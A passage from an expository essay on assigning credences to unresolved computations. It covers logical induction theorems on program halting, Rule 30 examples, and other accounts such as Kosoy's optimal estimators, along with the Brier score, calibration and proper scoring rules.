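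A procedure that Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944 shows how useful the first of these theorems is. It starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way, so that 4 becomes 2^2. It changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, then changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Goodstein proved that every starting number eventually reaches 0, but starting from 4, this takes more than 10^121,000,000 steps. Peano arithmetic can prove this result for any single starting number, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it can't prove it for all of them at once. Suppose program n runs the procedure starting from n. As n grows, the credence that a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic has on day n that program n halts approaches 1, although Peano arithmetic can't prove that all these programs halt.

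High credences for everything would satisfy Theorem 4.10.1, so it matters that Theorem 4.10.2 also holds. For example, a loop might subtract 2 from a number until it reaches 0. If program n starts the loop from 2n, it halts, and the credence that it halts approaches 1. If program n starts the loop from 2n + 1, Peano arithmetic proves that the number stays odd, and the credence approaches 0.

The theorems can also apply to other pairings of programs and days. For example, they apply to program n² on day n, because the programs numbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on also form a sequence that is easy to write down. By another theorem, once the credences are close to the right values, they stay close on all later days.

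The main restriction is that each theorem needs a list containing only programs of one kind, whereas a list of all programs mixes those that halt with those that don't. On that list, no logical inductor can have a day-n credence within 0.4 of the truth about program n for every n from some point on. Its credences are computable, so rounding them would then decide halting for all but finitely many programs, and a table could store the answers for the rest.

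### Three programs, exactly one of which halts

Many useful credences concern lists on which some programs halt and others don't. For example, for each n, three short programs Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ each count the black cells among the first 10↑↑n cells in the center column of Rule 30, where 10↑↑n is again a tower of n tens, and divide the count by 3. Aₙ halts if the remainder is 0, Bₙ if it is 1, and Cₙ if it is 2. Otherwise, each program loops forever. For n = 3, each would already have to go through 10 to the power of ten billion cells.

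Peano arithmetic proves that exactly one program in each group of three halts. Writing Pₙ(Aₙ) for the price on day n of "Aₙ halts", it follows that

Pₙ(Aₙ) + Pₙ(Bₙ) + Pₙ(Cₙ) → 1.

Suppose the prices were $0.50, $0.40 and $0.30. A trader could sell one share of each for $1.20 and later pay out exactly $1, whichever program halts. If the prices added up to $0.80, the trader could buy one share of each and gain $0.20. A trader that did this whenever the sum differed from $1 by more than some fixed amount would exploit the market if that happened infinitely often.

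The general result, called affine coherence, covers every linear relation between sentences. Let Sₙ be a sum such as 2φₙ − ψₙ + 1, where each sentence counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. If the coefficients are bounded, a program can write down Sₙ quickly, and Sₙ is at least b in every world that is consistent with the theory, then

lim inf Pₙ(Sₙ) ≥ b,

which means that for any ε above 0, Pₙ(Sₙ) eventually stays above b − ε. The same holds for upper limits. For example, if Bₙ halts whenever Aₙ does, the inductor's credence that Bₙ halts can't stay noticeably below its credence that Aₙ halts. If exactly three programs out of every seven halt, the seven credences add up to nearly 3, even if nobody can tell which three it will be.

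Coherence alone doesn't determine the three prices, since 1, 0 and 0 also add up to 1. If the remainders look random, another theorem does. Let tᵢ be 1 if the sentence φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false, and suppose the theory can settle every φᵢ. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if

(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p

for every choice of weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 that add up to infinity and that a trader could compute, including from the prices. In other words, no trader can pick out sentences that are true more or less often than the rest. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p. If the price were below p − ε infinitely often, a trader could buy at those times. A fraction p of its shares would pay out, so it would gain at least ε per share on average.

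Nobody has proved that the counts in Rule 30 are pseudorandom in this sense. If they are, and each remainder comes up a third of the time, the credences on day n approach these values:

| Number that the programs divide by 3 | Aₙ halts | Bₙ halts | Cₙ halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The count | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The count times n, when n is a multiple of 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The count squared | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

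If n is a multiple of 3, so is the count times n, and the halting theorems apply. A square never leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, so in the last row Cₙ provably never halts. Bₙ halts if the count itself leaves remainder 1 or 2, which happens two thirds of the time. The inductor combines what the theory can prove with the observed frequencies.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a form of calibration. Suppose infinitely many sentences in such a sequence have a price near 0.8 on their day. If the fraction of them that are true settles down, it settles near 0.8. But it need not settle when the outcomes depend on each other, so sensible credences can have a bad record for a long time. Suppose that programs come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and that for each block an unpredictable digit of π determines whether all its programs halt or none do. The right credence for each program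 is 1/2. If the block of 1,000 halts, at least 90 percent of the first 1,111 programs do. If the next block doesn't, at most 10 percent of the first 11,111 do.

### Programs that the theory cannot settle

The 215-state machine halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC can't prove that it does. In that case, by Theorem 4.10.3 of Garrabrant and colleagues, a logical inductor over ZFC has a credence on day n that the machine halts within 10↑↑n steps, and this credence approaches 0 as n grows. The same is true for any faster-growing computable limit.

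The credence that the machine halts at all behaves differently. By a theorem called non-dogmatism, P∞(φ) is above 0 if the theory can't disprove φ, and below 1 if it can't prove φ. To see why, suppose the theory can't disprove φ but the price of a share in φ approaches 0. A trader buys one share when the price is below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It spends at most $1 in total, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit. Some world in which φ is true always remains possible, so the trader's possible winnings have no upper limit.

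So the credence that the 215-state machine halts doesn't approach 0, although the machine never halts. The prover can't rule out worlds with "nonstandard" numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number, and in some of these worlds the machine halts after a nonstandard number of steps. Someone who asks whether a machine halts means after an ordinary number of steps, but for such machines the limiting credence also includes the possibility of halting after a nonstandard number.

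It still makes sense. If ZFC proves the link between the machine and its own consistency, coherence requires

P∞("the machine halts") = 1 − P∞("ZFC is consistent").

People who rely on ZFC can also condition on its consistency. The conditional credence in a sentence φ is the credence in "φ and ZFC is consistent" divided by the credence in "ZFC is consistent". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these conditional credences form a logical inductor over ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is consistent. This stronger theory proves that the machine never halts, so the conditional credence that it halts approaches 0.

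A much simpler rule seems to do better here. After a program has run for t steps without halting, the rule assigns a credence of 1/(t + 2) that it will ever halt. This credence approaches 0 for every program that never halts, whether or not a theory can prove that it never halts. But evidence about one program never changes the credence for another. For each of Goodstein's programs from number 4 on, the credence would fall close to 0 and stay there until the program halted.

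"This program never halts" means that for every t, the program hasn't halted after t steps. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can approach certainty in every true sentence of this "for every" form and also obey the probability rules in the limit. So logical induction, like any other computable method that obeys those rules in the limit, must fail to approach certainty about some programs that never halt.

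Some other proposals are even further from being computable. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that various natural ways of assigning probabilities to sentences of arithmetic lead to values that no formula of arithmetic can define, and therefore no program can compute. The most natural weaker version gives values that a formula can define but no program can compute. The limiting credences of a logical inductor are also definable but not computable, although a program can compute the inductor's credences for any given day.

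### Sentences about the inductor's own credences

Program D, which does the opposite of what its internal predictor outputs, has a counterpart for logical inductors. Program Dₙ computes the inductor's price on day n for the sentence "Dₙ halts", then halts if the price is below 0.8 and loops forever otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n approaches 0.8 as n grows, and that the same holds for any other threshold between 0 and 1.

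If the price were 0.7 on infinitely many days, traders could buy shares of a true sentence for 70 cents, and if it were 0.9, they could sell shares of a false one for 90 cents. Prices that balance these orders exist only because the orders have to change continuously with the price. No price would balance the orders of a trader that bought a whole share at any price below 0.8 and sold one at 0.8 or above.

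The price ends up so close to 0.8 that traders can't predict which side it is on. On some days it is slightly below and Dₙ halts, and on others it is slightly above and Dₙ loops. If the fraction of these programs that halt converges, it converges to 0.8. So although the inductor can't predict which of the programs halt, it can be calibrated over all credences within 0.01 of 0.8 taken together. But, as with the variants of D, no single exact credence can match the fraction that halt.

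The inductor also comes to have accurate credences about its own prices. If the price of φₙ on day n is clearly between 0.6 and 0.7, the inductor's credence that the price is in that range approaches 1. Its current credences also come to match the credences it expects to have later, since a reasoner who expects to become more confident, on average, should already be more confident now. Suppose its credence that a program halts is 0.3, and the prover will settle the question by a known later day. It should then expect its credence on that day to be 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7.

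### Limits of the guarantees

These theorems establish where credences end up, but not how soon. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can give, for each theorem φ and each ε > 0, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. If one did, we could decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching simultaneously for a proof and for a day on which its price is lower than the function allows for a theorem. One search would have to succeed, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem converges to less than 1. We could then decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

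*Logical Induction* shows that no logical inductor, however it is built, has a computable timetable for when its credences in all sentences will converge, so it is unreasonable to demand one. The paper leaves open how much faster the credences could converge if each day's calculation took longer. The result doesn't rule out useful timetables for narrower classes of sentences, such as those about simple loops, but the paper doesn't provide any.

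Their construction does limit how much money each trader can win. The merged trader wins at most $1 and the other traders in it lose at most $2, so the version of trader k with a budget of b dollars can win at most 3 × 2^(k + b) dollars. If the list orders programs by length, a trader with a 100-bit program is at about position 2^100 or later. The algorithm could therefore make an astronomical number of mistakes about a simple pattern before the guarantee was of any use. A limit on winnings doesn't bound the number of days with bad prices, because a trader with a small budget may have to wait for the prover to settle one share before it can buy the next.

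A second limit is that the definition of a logical inductor doesn't constrain prices on any finite set of days. By Theorem 4.6.1, if two sequences of prices differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. Roughly, this is because changing the prices on finitely many days can change a trader's winnings by only a finite amount. For example, we could set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to 0 and still have a logical inductor.

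Garrabrant and colleagues reply that a logical inductor always recovers from such errors. This doesn't help someone who has to judge a predictor by its credences so far, because some logical inductor starts with exactly the same credences, however foolish they are. A finite record can therefore never show that a predictor violates the logical induction criterion, so rejecting a bad predictor requires another standard.

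The algorithm is also far too slow to run. It finds prices by trying combinations of them and checking each combination against every relevant world. For only 100 sentences priced to the nearest cent, there are about 10^200 combinations and up to 2^100 worlds. There is also no way to focus the computation on a particular program, such as Antihydra.

Garrabrant and colleagues say they don't intend their logical induction algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictions exactly, but practical methods in machine learning also combine many predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest trying something similar for logical uncertainty, with a limited subject, a fixed set of fast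 traders and approximate prices. Experiments would be needed to find out whether such a system works well, and the theorems wouldn't automatically apply to it.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests using logical induction when programs that can read each other's code must decide whether to cooperate. One strategy is to cooperate only after finding a proof that the other program will cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that two programs with this strategy will cooperate with each other. But a program that meets an unfamiliar opponent may have to act before it finds a proof either way. Levine proposes that it could use a logical inductor's credence that the opponent will cooperate, updating that credence as the search for a proof continues.

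Logical induction can give the agent the credence it needs about a specific program, but it doesn't guarantee that the credence will be accurate by the agent's deadline. The criterion doesn't constrain the credences of any single day, so if the agent plays only once, any credence about its opponent is compatible with being a logical inductor.

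## Other accounts of a reasonable credence about a computation

Logical induction therefore can't help someone who has to bet once on one computation. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several other standards, which are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose a reasoner knows Rule 30 and has time to run it for only a thousand steps from a single black cell, or about a million cell updates. What credence should the reasoner have that the center cell is black after a million steps, or about a trillion updates?

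The thousand steps don't help much. By Wolfram's count, 481 of the first thousand center cells are black, and a thousand tosses of a fair coin would be at least that far from an even split about a quarter of the time.

### Credences that change through thinking

The statistician I. J. Good used the term *dynamic probability* for a probability that can change through thinking, without any new observation. His 1977 paper on the subject was about computer chess. The rules and the position determine the result of perfect play, but a program can't search the whole game, so it estimates its chances from a partial search and revises the estimate as it searches deeper.

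Credences about Rule 30 can change in the same way. Suppose the reasoner gets more computing time after all, and learns the colors of three cells in row 999,999 one at a time: the center cell and its two neighbors. If the reasoner had treated them as three independent tosses of a fair coin, the credence might develop like this:

| What the reasoner knows about row 999,999 | Credence that the next center cell is black |
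|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 |
| The left neighbor is white | 3/4 |
| The left neighbor and the center cell are white | 1/2 |
| Those two are white and the right neighbor is black | 1 |

If the left neighbor had been black, the credence would have dropped to 1/4 instead of rising to 3/4. Those two values average 1/2, so the reasoner could not have predicted the direction of the change.

Dynamic probabilities break the ordinary rules of probability because of the problem of logical omniscience. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's remark that such time-limited estimates "cannot obey the standard axioms of probability and utility theory". According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Good had already proposed a weaker requirement for limited reasoners in 1950. Good's *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) describes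 a theory that applies precise rules to subjective judgments. In the Rule 30 example, the rules turn 1/2 into 3/4, but the 1/2 comes from the judgment that the three cells are like coin tosses.

Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* responds to Savage's puzzle about betting on a remote digit of π by changing what counts as possible. Hacking counts something as possible for a person if they don't know it to be false. Someone can know A, and know that A implies B, and still not know B. On this account, a sure loss to a better-informed bookmaker doesn't make someone irrational. The account permits a credence of 1/2 in the millionth cell, but also 0.9. It even permits 1/2 for the cell after four steps, if the reasoner hasn't applied the rule.

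Haim Gaifman's 2004 account is stricter. It specifies a limited set of sentences and deductions, and requires credences to be consistent with whatever those deductions establish. If the deductions cover a thousand steps of Rule 30, the credence that a cell is black must be 0 or 1 for every cell in the first thousand rows. The deductions don't establish the color of the millionth center cell, so the credences that it is black and that it is white only have to add up to 1.

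We can add the three cells of row 999,999 to the set. If the reasoner has credence 1/2 that the left neighbor is black, whatever the colors of the other two, the credence that the center cell of the next row is black must also be 1/2, because changing the left neighbor always changes the result. But no deduction the reasoner can carry out requires a credence of 1/2 in the left neighbor. Gaifman's account requires credences to be consistent with one another, so the reasoner has to get that starting value from another source.

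### Priors over complete theories

Another approach does assign numerical probabilities to every sentence of a logical language. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, defines a probability on sentences by two conditions. Every valid sentence (one that is true however we interpret its nonlogical symbols) has probability 1, and if two sentences are incompatible, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. The paper proves that some probabilities of this kind also meet several further requirements, such as allowing general laws to be learned from examples.

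Abram Demski proposed a recipe for such a prior in the same year. The procedure draws sentences at random, with shorter ones more likely, and keeps each sentence that is consistent with those already kept. Running it forever produces a complete theory, one that settles every sentence. A sentence's prior probability is the chance that it ends up in the theory. Sentences that the usual axioms can't settle get sensible intermediate probabilities, and the reasoner can learn from observations by the standard rule.

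These priors bring back the problem of logical omniscience. A million steps of Rule 30 are a long but finite chain of deductions, so given the rule and the first row, the priors assign "the center cell is black" a probability of 1 or 0. A reasoner who can compute only a thousand steps can't use the prior to find out which.

We could try to shorten Demski's process by keeping any sentence that a thousand steps of checking don't show to be inconsistent. Then "black" and "not black" would both pass the check, and whichever came up first would exclude the other. Suppose each extra symbol halves a sentence's chance of being drawn, and "not" is one symbol. If no other sentences mattered, "black" would come first two thirds of the time, so the credence in black would be 2/3. If the language instead had a word for white and expressed black as "not white", the credence in black would be 1/3. So the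 credence would depend on the vocabulary and not on Rule 30.

### The best estimate a fast program can make

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, judges credences by their accuracy, compared with what other fast programs could achieve. (Alexander Appel is a coauthor of a later version.) For each size k, the theory needs a probability distribution over questions. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P takes k and x and returns a number in time polynomial in k. P is *optimal* if, for every other such program Q,

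E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over questions of size k, and ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and so on. Kosoy also considers weaker conditions on ε. An optimal estimator may be inaccurate, as long as no fast rival stays noticeably more accurate as k grows.

Kosoy proves that always answering 1/2 can be optimal. For example, take a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and suppose it never gives two inputs the same output. Choose random strings x and y of k bits, and reveal y and the function's output for x. The question is whether the number of places where x and y both have a 1 is odd. The revealed output determines x, and therefore the answer, but a fast program that did noticeably better than chance could be used to reverse the function. The proof assumes such one-way functions exist.

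We can ask what color Rule 30's center cell is after n steps, where n is a random k-digit number. Simulating n steps takes time exponential in k. If no fast program can predict these colors better than chance, 1/2 is an optimal estimate of the probability that the cell is black for every n, including the seven-digit case n = 1,000,000.

The result is different if we ask only about n = 10^k, so that there is one question of each size. One rival estimator could always answer 0 and another could always answer 1. For each k, one of them is right and has a penalty of 0, while the estimate 1/2 has a penalty of 0.25. An optimal estimator must do almost as well as both rivals at every size, so its penalty must approach 0. Therefore, either a fast method can find these colors almost perfectly or there is no optimal estimator. In this theory, 1/2 can be a good answer for a cell chosen at random from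 many, but not for a particular cell considered alone.

When there are many questions of each size, optimal estimators are calibrated under mild conditions and, under a slightly stronger definition, essentially unique. Calibration here means that if a fraction α of the estimates lie between a and b, the frequency of "yes" among those questions is also between a and b, give or take √(ε/α), where ε is again a quantity that shrinks as k grows. With ε = 0.0001, the margin is 0.02 if a quarter of the estimates are in the range, but 0.1 if only 1 percent are. Uniqueness means that the average squared difference between any two optimal estimators for the same questions approaches 0.

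Kosoy also shows how to find an optimal estimator, under one of the weaker conditions on ε, if we can quickly generate questions together with their answers. We try all programs up to some length on a sample of questions, then use the one with the lowest total penalty, much as in machine learning. This method works for a cryptographic generator, because we can choose a seed, run the generator and then hide the seed. Nobody knows a fast way to produce the answers for Rule 30 when n is very large, so the method doesn't work there.

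### Learning which promises to trust

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers an agent that faces a series of decisions and may get better at them. One example uses remote binary digits of π, and we can adapt it to Rule 30. In round t, the agent chooses between x_t dollars in cash and a ticket that pays a dollar if the center cell is black after 2^t steps. It also estimates how much it will receive.

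The agent considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward in every round. It has to meet two requirements:

- In the long run, its average estimate must not be higher than its average reward.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. In the rounds where the agent rejects it, the hypothesis's record so far (the total reward in its tests minus the total it promised) must fall without limit.

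Suppose that no program within the agent's computing budget can predict the colors, and that half of them are black.

| Hypothesis | Promise | Record in tests | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the cash | x_t | Always 0 | Eventually estimate at least x_t |
| Take the ticket | 49 cents | Rises by about 1 cent per test | Eventually estimate at least 49 cents |
| Take the ticket | 1 dollar | Falls by about 50 cents per test | May go on rejecting it |

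The same reasoning applies to a promise of 49.9 cents, or of any amount below 50. So in the limit the agent's estimate must be at least the larger of 50 cents and x_t, and the agent must earn that much on average. It can do this only by almost always taking the cash when x_t is above 50 cents and the ticket when x_t is below 50 cents. It then acts as if its credence in black were 1/2, even though credences aren't part of the theory.

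Under Kosoy's definition, 1/2 would not be optimal here, because there is only one cell per round. Kosoy compares estimators separately at each size, so one that always outputs 1 beats 1/2 whenever the cell is black. Oesterheld and colleagues add up results over rounds, so that estimator's losses on white cells also count.

They also give an algorithm for such an agent. In each round, the hypotheses compete in an auction, where each can bid up to the reward it promises if it has enough money. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and receives the reward. Its bid also serves as the agent's estimate of the reward. Each hypothesis gets a small allowance every round, for example 1/(n i²) dollars for hypothesis number i in round n. Over a million rounds, the allowances total about $24, so the agent overestimates its reward by at most a few thousandths of a cent per round on average.

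This algorithm is much more efficient than the one for logical induction, since it needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses do. But it can be extremely slow to find a good hypothesis. If the winning bid is always at least 40 cents, hypothesis number 1,000 can't afford its first test until more than 10^170,000 rounds have passed.

The theory also covers cases where the outcome depends on the agent's own choice, as with program D. Suppose one option pays 50 cents, and the other pays a dollar if the agent's program chooses the first option and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew it would take the 50 cents would see that the other option was worth a dollar and want to switch. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this contradiction by considering only the reward the agent actually receives. Choosing the second option always pays nothing, so the agent learns to take the 50 cents nearly every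 time.

Their theory doesn't require the agent's estimates for different bets to be consistent with each other, as a logical inductor's credences eventually are. They leave open whether they could add this requirement. They also say that an agent need not start with even odds on digits of π, and that no theory can provide the odds at which to bet on something like Goldbach's conjecture in practice.

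### Can a settled fact have a probability?

A skeptic might say that only 0 and 1 can be correct probabilities for the millionth cell. Its color is the same in every run, so there is no frequency to measure, and the reasoner already has all the information that determines it. On this view, a credence of 1/2 describes only the reasoner's ignorance. Kosoy's proofs about single questions seem to support the skeptic.

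One reply is that people have to make decisions before they know the answer. Kosoy imagines a friend who sees the license plate number 7614829 and offers odds of 10 to 1 that it isn't prime. About one in 16 numbers of that size is prime, but this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the probability to about 24 percent. At that probability, betting a dollar that the number is prime has an expected profit of about $1.60. The number is 271 × 28,099, so the bet loses, but accepting it was still reasonable for someone who couldn't factor the number in time.

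MacFie's *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) models fair bets on unproved mathematical statements, and also considers traders with limited computing resources. Limiting the traders' resources answers the objection that a bookmaker who knows the result can always win. But MacFie accepts that some subjectivity would remain if mathematicians attached probabilities to unproved theorems. A reasoner who has to bet must act on some credence, but the need to bet doesn't establish which one.

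Frequencies can help justify a credence near 1/2. The millionth cell is one of many center cells whose colors a reasoner can't compute in a thousand steps. About half of the first million center cells are black, so always giving a credence of 0.9 for black would produce a mean squared error about 0.16 higher over those cells than always giving 1/2. The skeptic can object that the cell also belongs to other classes, such as all black cells or all white cells, where the frequency of black is 1 or 0. But a reasoner with a thousand steps can't use those frequencies, because it can't tell which of the two classes the cell is in. If the column is unpredictable, every large class that the reasoner can recognize has a frequency of black near 1/2.

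The credence of 1/2 therefore depends on the reasoner's computing budget and on which questions we group together, so the skeptic is right that it isn't a property of the cell alone. A reasoner who could run a trillion updates should have a credence of 0 or 1 instead. The number still isn't arbitrary, because once we fix the budget and the questions, some credences do predictably better than others.

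The skeptic also can't explain how to decide what to compute. Suppose guessing the cell's color correctly wins a dollar. With a credence of 1/2, a guess is worth 50 cents, so computing the answer is worth up to another 50 cents. With a credence of 0.95, computing it is worth only 5 cents. A reasoner allowed only credences of 0 and 1 would always be certain already, so computing would never seem worth anything.

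This also applies to parts of a computation. Learning the color of the left neighbor in row 999,999 raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/2 to 3/4, so it is worth 25 cents, while learning only the other two colors leaves the chance at 1/2 and is worth nothing. The same choice arises when Good's chess program selects which moves to examine further, and when someone has a hundred programs to check but time to run only ten. In Savage's puzzle, the reasoner should compute the digit of π only if doing so costs less than the expected gain.

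### Judging a single predictor

Suppose that the center column of Rule 30 is unpredictable within the reasoner's budget, and that half of its cells are black in the long run. The accounts then compare like this:

| Account | Credence that the millionth cell is black | What can rule out a predictor after finitely many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/2, if the reasoner judges the cells to be like coin tosses | A conflict with connections it has worked out |
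| Hacking | Any value | A conflict with what it knows |
| Gaifman | Any value | A conflict with the permitted deductions |
| Priors over theories | 0 or 1 | Any credence that differs from the truth |
| Kosoy | 1/2 as one of many random cells, no verdict on the cell alone | Nothing |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | No value for one cell, but bets approach those of credence 1/2 | Nothing |
| Logical induction | No value for one day, but credences approach 1/2 | Nothing |

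A predictor might give every center cell that it lacks the resources to compute a credence of 0.9 of being black and 0.1 of being white. Good, Hacking and Gaifman have rules that would exclude credences adding up to 1.3, but these credences are consistent. The criteria of Kosoy, of Oesterheld and colleagues, and of logical induction rule out giving such answers forever but allow any finite number of them. Kosoy explains that a requirement for every size would make little sense because a program can always have finitely many correct answers built in.

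We can get a usable test from Kosoy's definition by giving up some generality. We fix a finite list of rivals in advance, such as all programs of up to 20 bits (about two million), and allow each a thousand steps per question. We then draw 100,000 cells at random from the first billion center cells, whose colors Wolfram has published. A standard inequality in statistics implies at least a 99 percent chance that every rival's average penalty on this sample will be within 0.01 of its average over the whole billion.

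The predictor that always answers 0.9 would fail, because its penalty would be about 0.41, while always answering 1/2 gives 0.25. A predictor that passed might still have a higher penalty than a longer program that wasn't on the list. But the list needs a limit on program length, because a program that stored all billion colors would have a penalty of 0 without being able to predict the next cell.

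## Scoring and calibrating a program predictor

The squared penalty in the last few examples, averaged over many questions, is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is 0 for a predictor that is always certain and right, and 1 for one that is always certain and wrong. Many people judge predictors by calibration instead, which is easier to explain but much easier to achieve without knowing anything.

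### Calibrated and useless

A program predictor is calibrated if a fraction p of the programs to which it gives credence p of halting do halt. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes this with a curve that plots how often events happened against the stated credence, which is the diagonal for a calibrated forecaster.

Recall that 65.6 percent of the termination tasks in SV-COMP 2025 terminate. A predictor that answers 0.656 for every task, without reading any code, is perfectly calibrated on this set. Its Brier score is

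0.656 × (1 − 0.656)² + 0.344 × 0.656² = 0.656 × 0.344 = 0.226,

which is only slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 1/2. It is also useless to someone deciding which programs to check first, because it gives them all the same credence.

Now imagine a predictor that does read the code, and sorts 1,000 tasks with the same base rate into three groups:

| Group | Tasks | Tasks that terminate | Credence |
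|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly seems to end | 600 | 588 | 0.98 |
| Hard to tell | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Seems to loop forever | 300 | 18 | 0.06 |

This predictor is calibrated too, but its Brier score is 0.054. The difference is due to sharpness, measured here as the average squared distance between the credences and the base rate. Sharpness is 0.172 for this predictor and 0 for the constant predictor. For a calibrated predictor, the Brier score is exactly p(1 − p) minus sharpness, where p is the base rate.

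For predictors that aren't calibrated, Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use a standard way to split the Brier score into two parts. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each credence and the fraction of programs with that credence that halt. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes among programs with the same credence, so it is low if the predictor separates programs that halt from programs that don't. The two add up to the Brier score. Here are four predictors, three of which sort the tasks in the same way but attach different credences to the groups (the last column is explained below):

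| Credences | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.656 for every task | 0 | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.64 |
| 0.98, 0.50 and 0.06 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.20 |
| 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.31 |
| 1, 0.50 and 0 | 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.055 | Infinite |

The third predictor is badly calibrated but still far better than the constant one, and its calibration is easy to fix. If 98 percent of the programs it rates at 0.80 terminate, we can read its 0.80 as 0.98. Foster and Hart prove that this works even while the answers are still coming in. If we replace each credence with the fraction of earlier programs given that credence that terminated, the long-run Brier score falls by at least the calibration score, whatever order the programs come in. Relabeling can't help the constant predictor, because it puts every program in one group.

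Splitting the Brier score into miscalibration and refinement only makes sense if credences repeat. If a predictor never gives the same credence twice, every program is in its own group, the refinement score is 0, and the whole Brier score counts as miscalibration. In practice, people group similar credences, such as those from 0.75 to 0.85, and need many programs in each group. If 50 programs each have an independent 0.8 probability of halting, the fraction that halt will typically differ from 0.8 by about 0.06 by chance.

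### Penalties that reward honest credences

A scoring rule is strictly proper if people expect the lowest penalty only when they state their actual credence. Suppose someone's credence is p and they state q. Under the Brier score, the penalty they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²,

which is lowest when q = p. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln of the credence given to what actually happened, so a credence of 0.98 in the truth costs 0.02 and a credence of 0.02 costs 3.9.

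Some natural penalties aren't proper. For example, if the penalty were the distance between the credence and the outcome, it would push people to claim certainty. Someone with a credence of 0.656 would expect a penalty of 0.451 for stating 0.656 but only 0.344 for stating 1.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for credences near 0 and 1. Suppose one person gives a credence of 1 in 1,000 that Antihydra halts, and another uses the random model's probability of 10^−28,723,042,565. If it halts, the Brier penalty is practically 1 for both, but the logarithmic penalty is 6.9 for the first person and about 66 billion for the second. If it never halts, the second person's logarithmic penalty is only 0.001 lower than the first's. The logarithmic score is therefore better at exposing unjustified near-certainty.

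The drawback of the logarithmic score is that one case can outweigh all the others. The last predictor in the table was certain about 900 programs and wrong about 30 of them, which makes its score infinite. The score would also be infinite if the predictor had been right every time but one of the recorded answers was wrong. The Brier score is safer when the recorded answers are in doubt, as they often are for programs.

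### An opponent who knows the forecasting rule

Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that people whose beliefs follow the rules of probability must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. They may still be miscalibrated. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no forecasting rule is calibrated on every possible sequence of events if the record so far fully determines each forecast.

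The proof uses a function f that maps every number x between 0 and 1 to a different number in that range. If each event to which the rule gives probability x happens with probability f(x), the fraction of those events that happen approaches f(x) rather than x. Program D, which does the opposite of what the predictor inside it expects, is the case where f(x) is 1 for x up to 1/2 and 0 above that. On a series of such programs, the calibration score is never below 0.25.

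In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) showed that forecasters who choose their forecasts partly at random can be calibrated on any sequence, to within as small an error as they like.

One simple method uses the credences 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each credence x, the forecaster keeps a running total of the outcome (1 or 0) minus x. A positive total means x has been too low so far. The total for 0 can't be negative and the total for 1 can't be positive. So either some total is 0, and the forecaster uses that credence, or there are two neighboring credences where the lower has been too low and the higher too high.

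Suppose the total is 3 for credence 0.5 and −1 for credence 0.6. The forecaster then chooses 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 0.6 with probability 3/4, in inverse proportion to the size of the totals. To see whether the totals are getting out of hand, we can multiply each total by its expected change and add the results:

- If the event happens: ¼ × 3 × 0.5 + ¾ × (−1) × 0.4 = 0.075.
- If it doesn't: ¼ × 3 × (−0.5) + ¾ × (−1) × (−0.6) = 0.075.

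The result is the same either way, so an opponent gains nothing by choosing the outcome. It is also small, because it is proportional to the 0.1 gap between the two credences. Over a long series, the average miscalibration therefore stays below about 0.1, and a finer list of credences makes it smaller.

Gupta and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the opponent in this theorem may see everything except the forecaster's random choices. A program that contains the predictor's code can't predict coin tosses made after it was written. But if it can read the published credence before it acts, randomizing doesn't help. Gupta and Ramdas also prove that, in general, the calibration error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T after T forecasts, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many forecasts.

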